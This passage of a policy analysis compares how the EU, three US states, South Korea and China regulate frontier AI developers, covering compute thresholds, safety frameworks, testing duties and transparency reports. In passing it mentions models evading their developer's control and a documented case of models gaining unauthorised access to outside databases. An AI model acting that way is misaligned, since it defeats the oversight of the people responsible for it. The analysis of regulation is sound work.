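Australia's abandoned guardrails are the closest match, and Britain's unfulfilled promise of 2024 is similar. In both countries, soft law replaced a binding proposal, whatever ministers intended. India and Singapore describe their guidance as voluntary, so it is hard to accuse them of presenting it as binding. The US administration also fits poorly, because it openly wants less regulation. The United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries endorsed at the Paris summit in February 2025.

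Marchant argues that soft law can have force. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he gives the example of stem cell research, where scientists must show that they followed agreed standards to publish in the top journals. *Soft law 2.0* lists insurance, grant funding and the threat of stricter law as other sources of pressure to comply. Video game publishers, for example, created their own age ratings to avoid government regulation.

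This is a good argument about soft law in general, but it applies less well to the five governments' dealings with frontier developers, who can do without academic journals and most public grants. Government contracts offer some leverage, which the US has used to promote political neutrality. The threat of legislation probably offers more, but ministers weaken it when they tell companies that no bill is coming.

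A more hopeful explanation is that strategies are a first step towards law. *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (Jones, 2023; last updated October 2026) observes that governments often, if not always, begin with a strategy or ethics policy before they legislate, as the EU and South Korea did. This doesn't show that a strategy usually leads to a law, because other countries published a strategy and went no further.

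The EU is the best case for this view. Its expert group published voluntary ethics guidelines in 2019 with seven requirements, including transparency, fairness and accountability. One member of the group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, soon called the exercise ethics washing in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. Two years later the European Commission proposed the AI Act, with fines of up to 6% of global turnover. *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the Act would make regulation enforceable, whereas the guidelines had been voluntary. Metzinger's criticism may have been fair to the guidelines, but it would have been wrong as a prediction that no binding rules would be proposed.

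In the EU, the ethics guidelines helped produce an AI law, but even there they don't explain why the law covers frontier developers. Roberts and colleagues criticised the Commission's approach for focusing on risks to individuals from particular systems and neglecting wider disruption to society. The draft law contained no special duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators added those during negotiations, after the release of ChatGPT had changed the debate.

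The first-step theory fits the five governments poorly so far. Britain and Australia each moved closer to legislation and then stopped, while the United States moved away from it. India and Singapore could still legislate, as Japan did with its largely unenforceable 2025 Act, but their guidance gives no sign of a general law on frontier models. It may be too early to judge, since the EU took five years to get from guidelines to a law in force, but the theory can't be disproved unless it sets a time limit.

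The third explanation, which most of these governments give themselves, is that they deliberately rely on existing law. This is reasonable for many values. Employers can't lawfully discriminate by race even when software makes the choice, and a company that misleads customers about its chatbot may breach consumer law. Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle*, compared 11 sets of AI rules and found that governments drew on ten policy areas and turned each principle into different requirements. There is little reason to expect one new statute to cover all of them.

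The existing-law explanation fits Britain, India, Singapore and Australia better than the other two do. It also accounts for their narrow new rules, which ministers introduced where they saw specific gaps. It fits the United States only in part, because the federal government is also trying to remove state rules that fill gaps in federal law.

The argument that existing laws make new rules for frontier developers unnecessary is much stronger for fairness and privacy than for safety. Discrimination and consumer laws generally apply once someone uses a system and it affects another person. Data protection law can apply earlier, to personal data used in training. None of these laws gives a regulator much basis for asking whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, or for requiring the company to test for that.

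## Which developers and models the laws reach

Legislators who want to regulate frontier developers need a definition that identifies them, ideally before they finish training a dangerous model. The EU, South Korea and the three US states do this mainly by training compute. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and the others' is 10^26. Some of the strongest models of 2026 fall below the higher threshold, so the choice of number affects which leading models a law covers.

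### The thresholds

The EU AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. Providers in the lower tier mostly have to provide documentation, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10^23 training operations as a rough indicator that a model belongs in that tier. The upper tier is for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold.

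The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, its benchmark results and how many European businesses use it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies the EU's lower threshold and the Commission's power to designate models as two differences from American bills.

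The three US state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The heavier duties fall only on large developers, meaning those that pass the $500 million revenue test. California's test counts a corporate group's revenue from any source, so an oil company that trained a frontier model would be a large developer immediately, while a lab with billions in investment but no sales would not.

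An earlier version of California's SB 53 covered more companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes that the bill's sponsors made to satisfy opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, so changing the definition now requires a new law.

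The enforcement decree for South Korea's AI Basic Act sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations. It applies the safety duties only to systems that also use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A developer whose system exceeds the threshold can therefore still argue that the duties don't apply to it.

China and Japan have no compute threshold. China's 2023 measures apply to generative AI services for the public, with extra requirements for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

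| Law | Training compute | Other tests | Link to the territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (upper tier) | More than 10^25 | Provider can contest; Commission can designate smaller models | Placing the model on the EU market |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | None in the definitions |
| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 10^26 | Same revenue test | Developing, deploying or operating a model in New York |
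| Illinois Act | More than 10^26 | Same revenue test | Developing, deploying or operating a model in Illinois |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea), safety duties | At least 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology; broad and serious risk | Effects on the Korean market or users |
| Generative AI measures (China) | None | Service open to the public | Offering the service in mainland China |

### Counting the operations

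Developers rarely publish their compute totals, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate the total for the main training run:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula counts only the active parameters.

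Take a model with 200 billion active parameters (2 × 10^11) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13):

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

This is more than twice the EU threshold but about a quarter of the American one. The developer would need about 83 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 with the same number of active parameters.

A very capable model can fall below both thresholds. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, the model underlying the R1 reasoning system that unsettled stock markets in January 2025. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Such a model would enter the upper tier only if the Commission designated it.

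The legal totals include more computing than the main training run. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, developers must add later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs) and other material modifications. In the worked example, the developer could still use 7.6 × 10^25 operations for later training, over three times the original run, before reaching California's threshold. The EU Act's recitals also mention computing used to generate synthetic training data, but California's definition does not. A developer that uses one model to generate much of the next model's training data could therefore have a higher total under EU law.

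A start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model will usually stay outside these rules. California defines a frontier developer by how much computing power the developer itself "has used, or intends to use". Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

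California's wording may also leave a gap for corporate groups, because the revenue test includes affiliates' revenue while the compute test refers to one person. Suppose one subsidiary trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a sister company added 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total would exceed 10^26, but neither company would have used that much. A court might well treat them as a single developer, though the definition doesn't settle the point.

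### Models below the American line

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He attributes the efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a Twitter clarification reported on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). It is therefore close to the total that SB 53 uses, and the models trained with less than 10^26 operations are not frontier models under any of the three state laws.

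Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same LessWrong thread, notes that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. One such model would be enough, because California's definition includes anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model.

What Anthropic owes for its smaller models depends on whether a duty attaches to the company or to the model:

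- **The company.** A large frontier developer must have a published safety framework and an anonymous channel for staff to raise concerns. These duties continue even if it releases no frontier model that year.
- **The model.** Transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use all concern particular frontier models.

Even the company's duties depend partly on the threshold. The framework needs to cover only the developer's frontier models. The Act also defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk from a frontier model, which narrows both the ban on misleading statements about such risks and the protection for staff who report them. An employee worried about a smaller model may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

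SB 53 does not require a transparency report, a published summary of risk assessments or an incident report for a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, though Anthropic can provide them voluntarily. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations and is on the European market, the EU's upper-tier duties still apply.

As a result, an older model trained inefficiently can be subject to California's rules while a more capable successor is not. A new company that used efficient methods from the start might build models as strong as Anthropic's without ever becoming a frontier developer under those rules.

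### Developers in other places

The EU's rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and a provider outside the EU usually has to appoint a representative there. A company can avoid the duties for a particular model by keeping it off the EU market. South Korea's Act covers conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users, and foreign companies above certain revenue or user thresholds must appoint a domestic agent.

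China's measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a Chinese lab that develops a model but does not offer it to the public there, although other Chinese laws may still apply.

The New York and Illinois laws refer to developing, deploying or operating a model in the state. California's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention location, but the Attorney General would still need a court with jurisdiction over the company, which usually depends on the company's dealings with the state. California would find it much easier to sue a foreign developer that sells subscriptions to Californians than one whose only connection to the state is that someone there downloaded its model.

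In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The ruling supports state laws on what companies sell within the state, but it is less clear how far it would support a state law on training done elsewhere, for a model that nobody in the state can use.

The question may rarely arise for the largest companies. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will operate in those states as well as the rest of the country. This argument is convincing for published documents, since anyone can read a framework posted on a website.

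### Internal models, open weights and exemptions

SB 53 can apply to a model that no customer ever uses. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. A large developer's framework must cover risks from internal use, and the duty to report incidents applies whether or not a model is released. The transparency report is required only when a model is deployed, so a company could use a powerful model for its own research indefinitely without publishing one.

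The EU's lower compute threshold gives it little advantage in reaching models used only internally. The Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a model being placed on the market. Its recitals exclude a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An unreleased model that a lab uses only to speed up its own research could easily meet that description. If the lab later releases the model, the duties cover its whole life, including development, under the Commission's guidelines.

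SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. The EU Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk.

Neither approach does much about what happens after someone downloads an open-weight frontier model. A person who removes the model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning will normally be below the compute thresholds for modifiers, so only the original developer has frontier duties. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, so its risk assessment before release is the law's main chance to prevent the harm.

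Other exemptions depend on purpose or timing. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity and information already publicly accessible in a similar form. The EU exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and AI systems used only for military or national security purposes. South Korea exempts AI used only for defence or national security. Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

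### Compute and the alternatives

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do because they usually have to decide who is covered before anyone can test the model. A developer can predict its compute total when it plans a training run. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares most small companies, and a single number is harder to dispute than a phrase such as "highly capable".

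California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. It must consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how simple that is to determine and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can estimate compute early and compare it with a threshold easily, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it. After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov halved his estimate of the hardware behind one family of Claude models, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000. A regulator without access to company records would also have difficulty estimating compute.

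The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of frontier AI burdens relatively benign models. A fixed compute threshold becomes prone to this problem as hardware gets cheaper, because more companies can afford to cross it. It also becomes too narrow as algorithms improve, because developers can build dangerous models with less compute. Both trends are under way, so raising or lowering the threshold fixes one problem but worsens the other.

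A sharp threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports this worry about both the compute and revenue thresholds. The compute threshold seems easier to game, because few companies would turn away large revenues to avoid some paperwork.

**Revenue and spending.** In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal threshold of 10^25 operations combined with a financial test, which a developer would meet with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. The spending option would cover a well-funded lab with no product. In October the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that an Anthropic-written bill then circulating in Congress would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond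 Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. Anthropic's June proposal would exclude start-ups below both financial limits. But if training at 10^25 operations becomes routine, the financial test will mostly determine which developers are covered, and it would include many large software companies far from the frontier.

**Capability.** Anthropic also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. This would target dangerous capabilities directly, but a developer would learn whether it was covered only after training and testing, and would have an incentive to test less thoroughly. Measures taken earlier in training are less informative. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed setting shared limits on AI development using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. But a legal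 threshold based on loss would have treated three successive Claude Sonnet models as equals. They had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, Radar Digital reports.

The Commission's power to designate individual models is the most direct way to cover an efficient model such as DeepSeek's V3. It works only if the regulator notices the model in time and has the expertise to judge it. Companies also get less warning than they would under a compute threshold, and a government could use the power to favour some developers over others. The EU reduces these problems by keeping the compute presumption for ordinary cases and listing criteria for the exceptions. California could do the same, but the legislature would first have to give an agency the kind of power it removed from SB 53.

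## Safety: duties to test models and manage risk

Most of the rules in the EU, the United States, China and South Korea require developers to test their models and manage the risks, but they differ in who decides whether the result is good enough. None of them limits how much a model may help someone build a biological weapon in the way a food regulator can set a maximum level of lead in baby food and test for it.

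### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU's upper tier. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the text, which contains four duties. One is to report serious incidents, and the other three concern the safety of the model itself:

- **Evaluation.** The provider must evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, for example by tricking it into explaining how to produce a nerve agent.
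- **Risk mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from developing, releasing or using the model.
- **Cybersecurity.** It must adequately protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The Act's recitals explain its purpose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should evaluate a model, particularly before its first release, using their own staff or independent testers as appropriate.

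The words "adequate" and "state of the art" refer to standards outside the company, so a provider can't comply just by doing what it normally does. But the article doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or which test results should stop a release. The EU plans to fill some of this gap with harmonised standards, technical standards written at the Commission's request. Until a standard exists for these duties, a provider can rely on the Code of Practice. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

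### How the Code of Practice turns the duties into steps

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a process that a signatory must complete at least once before it releases a model:

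1. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The signatory must also look for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure or democratic processes.
2. **Analyse each risk.** The signatory describes how the harm could happen, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number, or a rating such as "moderate" or "critical".
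3. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The signatory compares the results with the criteria in its safety framework. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and users may find ways around its safeguards.
4. **Reduce any unacceptable risk.** It adds safeguards and then starts again from the first step.

For the four compulsory risks, the criteria in the third step are risk tiers, which the company defines by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. For instance, a company might set one biology tier at a model that helps trained scientists work faster, and a higher one at a model that enables a beginner to make a known pathogen. The company must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

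Under the Code, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as holding the model back, restricting access or withdrawing it.

But the company chooses the tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable. A cautious company could set its beginner tier at any meaningful help with a pathogen, while a less cautious one could wait until the model can guide someone through the whole process. The drafters moved towards this flexibility over time. Their third draft, in March 2025, removed key performance indicators and gave providers more room in how they met the safety aims, according to Lexis+, a legal information service.

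Other parts of the Code also limit the company's discretion. The company must set its criteria in advance and justify them. Its methods must usually be at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. It must also send the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework and a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The report includes all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen input and output examples from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. This makes it harder for a company to show only its best results.

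The AI Office doesn't approve models before release. The Model Report is due by the day the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can submit the full version up to 15 business days later if it first sends an interim report with its justification. The public may therefore already be using a model when the AI Office first sees the detailed test results.

Security is the one area where the Code comes close to setting a fixed minimum. Signatories must design their protections to stop, among others, a group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. The group would have its own hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

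### What signing the Code gives a company

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. The Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory's risk tiers were too lax. Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

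About 26 companies signed at the start (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The number of signatories is a poor measure of the safety chapter's reach, since its drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have duties under Article 55. Many companies signed for the chapters on transparency and copyright, which cover all general-purpose models.

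Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter of the Code. It said it supports AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach", as TechInformed reported. It has therefore made the same safety commitments as OpenAI or Google, but must find its own way to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

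Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path. No Chinese company was on the original list of signatories, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI were still absent in September 2026. The US government also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

If Meta puts a model with systemic risk on the European market, it must still meet every obligation in Article 55, and the Commission must judge whatever evidence Meta offers. This could hurt Meta, because it can't point to an agreed method, or help it, if the Commission lacks the staff to challenge an unfamiliar one. In a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable.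 What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It then became more urgent for the Commission to be able to judge such evidence.

### Safety frameworks in three American states

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Most leading American developers already had one. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and none from DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu AI's international name) or Alibaba Cloud.

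The law defines the harm that the framework must address. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
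- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

This includes most of what the EU's four compulsory risks cover, but leaves out mass manipulation unless it leads to one of these events.

The law doesn't specify how likely such an event must be before a developer has to act, and it lets the company set the capability thresholds. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the framework must also describe how the company applies safeguards based on its tests and how it reviews the results when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.

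That leaves out the Code's most important step, a commitment not to proceed if a signatory finds a risk unacceptable. A Californian developer has made that commitment only if its own framework includes it. If the framework promises only that senior managers will consider the test results, the developer can release the model despite bad results and still comply, as long as the managers considered them. The legislature seems to have understood this. In the Act's findings, it says it intends to create more transparency and that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

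The two systems can reinforce each other, however. *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the Code and also on SB 53. If a company used one framework for both places and published the Code's rule against proceeding, California's Attorney General could sue the company for breaking that rule, even though California's legislature didn't write it. A cautious company lawyer might therefore keep two documents, with fewer promises in the one published for California.

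SB 53 and the Illinois Act both require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing. In Illinois, a different schedule requires the state agency's agreement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

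The weak point is the phrase "any assessment", because the state receives summaries only of the assessments a company has made. A company that rarely assesses internal use will have little to send. Its framework must cover the risks of internal use, but the company decides how often to assess them.

The New York and Illinois laws also let the company set the thresholds, although Illinois requires an annual outside audit. CSIS finds that safety frameworks and risk assessments recur across American and foreign laws, and describes them as part of an emerging global baseline. For now, governments agree more on which documents a developer should produce than on how safe its models should be.

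### China's assessment, filing and pass marks

In practice, most general chatbots count as services that could influence public opinion, so Article 17 of China's 2023 measures requires their providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Providers normally do both before launch.

The measures are fairly general, and technical documents fill in the details. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an early draft of one of these as a supporting document with more specific and practical requirements. The current version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks and explains how to test for them.

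A provider first builds banks of test questions, which it should update at least monthly. Testers then draw random samples and check the model's answers.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| The same, checked by keywords and software | 2,000 (same bank) | 1,000 | At least 90% |
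| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A model could therefore produce prohibited content in 100 of 1,000 sampled answers and still pass. The standard also covers training data. Providers may not use a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or harmful. In a manual check of at least 4,000 filtered items of each type, such as text or images, at least 96% must be clean.

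The list of risks starts with political content. Its first heading, "socialist core values", covers eight categories, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and promoting separatism, along with violence, obscenity and harmful false information. Nine kinds of discrimination follow. The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of these 17 categories and at least 20 on each of the others, such as breaches of privacy or intellectual property.

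A company can't pass by making its model refuse every political question, because the bank of questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, culture, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects. The model's answers must also stay within the rules.

Compliance with these political rules is far easier to measure than compliance with most of the safety duties in the EU or California. A Chinese provider can calculate whether its model has passed, but a European regulator has no numerical threshold to compare with a company's estimate of biological risk.

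This is partly because the harms differ. A reviewer with a list can usually recognise prohibited speech, because the text itself is the violation. Finding out whether a model's advice would really help someone build a biological weapon may take experts or a trial with volunteers. A 90% pass rate would also make little sense for a danger where one successful answer might be enough to cause the harm. None of the 31 categories specifically covers help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping human control, so a model could meet every pass mark and still be dangerous in the ways that most concern European and Californian legislators.

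The pass marks also have limited legal force. The "GB/T" in GB/T 45654 marks the standard as recommended, so it isn't binding by itself. Its force comes from the compulsory assessment and filing it was written to support, and officials can use it when they judge a provider. The 90% requirement is in the main text, but the sizes of the question banks and the refusal rates are in an appendix labelled "for reference". CSET, which translated the standard, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

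Companies also have some influence here. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, and each provider writes its own test questions. Easy questions would make the 90% mark easier to reach, although the standard defines them as questions capable of producing risky answers. In China, unlike in California, the state has chosen the list of harms and the result a model needs.

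### South Korea's duties for high-compute models

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to AI systems that exceed the country's compute threshold and meet its technology and risk tests. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout these systems' lives. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), this may involve a risk management plan and measures to protect users, and operators report to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

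These duties are separate from those for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used in sensitive areas. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system could be subject to both. A powerful model used in a hospital might have to meet the safety duties because of how it was trained and the high-impact duties because of where it is used.

Under the ministry's draft notice, as described by Baker Botts, an operator would submit its results within three months of confirmation that the system is covered, within a month of a material change or a newly found risk, and once a year after that. The ministry would therefore also hear about risks that appear after release.

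As in the EU, the law names the steps but sets no acceptable level of risk, so the operator first judges what is acceptable. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says the ministry can then investigate and order changes. These powers let the ministry reject a weak assessment. But South Korea has no equivalent of the Code's detailed risk tiers and list of risks that must be assessed, so operators have less guidance on what the ministry will accept.

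ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, criticised the Act for relying on compute thresholds and "process-heavy reporting" instead of overseeing how AI systems perform. This describes the Act fairly, since a company could complete every report on time and learn little about whether its model is safe. But overseeing performance requires deciding what counts as good performance, and legislators had no accepted measure for catastrophic risks.

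Korean officials presented the duties as a world first when the Act took effect in January 2026 (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). That claim is hard to accept because Article 55 had applied in the EU since August 2025, although the Commission couldn't yet enforce it.

### Should companies write their own standards?

Critics of the American laws object that a company can set itself low standards and then meet them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". The public can read a company's plans in its published framework and may find them poor, but the law gives nobody the power to demand better ones.

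Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies' frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, and they argued that investors won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company that starts out caring about safety would come under pressure to loosen its rules. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework, but it doesn't prevent the change.

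ARI (2026) proposes keeping the frameworks and adding federal minimum standards for them, with independent checks on whether developers comply. A regulator could then assess whether a company's plan is adequate as well as whether the company has followed it.

The most developed defence of the present approach is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they write detailed ones now, but may expose society to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Governments can check that evidence and use it to write better rules later.

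The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned. The approach also had support at Carnegie, where *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) described SB 53, then untested, as a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence.

Some of the people behind the 2026 report now have a stake in the outcome, which they disclose, though their arguments still need an answer. One author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the California office that receives developers' reports. An adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.

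Both sides cite growing evidence of danger. ARI quotes the leaders of the California report, including Cuéllar, who wrote in June 2025 that evidence of weapons and loss-of-control risks had grown since their March draft. Ziosi and colleagues agree that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, such as models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. They also expect further rules to follow SB 53. The two sides disagree mainly over whether anyone knows enough to write a good minimum standard today.

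Ziosi and colleagues have the better argument on capability thresholds. There is no agreed measure of how much biological help is too much, and numbers written into AI law can become outdated quickly, as California's compute threshold already has.

The argument is much weaker for security and basic testing. The Code already sets a minimum level of attacker that developers must be able to keep out, and a law could adopt something similar without waiting for a better science of AI risk. The law could also require particular kinds of tests, such as comparing how well people complete a dangerous task with and without the model, without specifying how to interpret the results.

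If self-written frameworks are meant to produce evidence, the EU's design also seems better suited to that than California's. The AI Office receives full evaluation results and random samples of a model's answers. California mostly receives summaries, and companies may define their thresholds differently, so its officials will find it hard to tell whether one model is safer than another.

Someone also has to turn the evidence into rules. California's annual review covers only the law's definitions, and no agency has to recommend minimum thresholds or decide when the science is ready. Illinois goes a little further by requiring its agency to propose updates to the Act in a public report every year from 2029. For now, all three states' laws allow a developer to set lax thresholds as long as it follows its framework and describes it honestly.

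## Transparency: duties to publish and to document

Developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk from a model is acceptable, so their disclosure duties matter. The laws require them to give different information to the public, to businesses that build products on a model, and to regulators.

### What the public receives

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the basic report consists of the developer's web address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else they did to follow their safety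 framework. They can put all this in a system card, the long report on testing that developers usually publish with a new model. New York will require the same report from January 2027.

The EU AI Act has no public equivalent. Detailed test results go to the AI Office, and signatories of the Code of Practice publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Open-source providers are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation duties, but they must publish this summary too. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the summary must appear on the provider's website and wherever the provider publicly distributes the model, and it can give less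 detail on licensed data.

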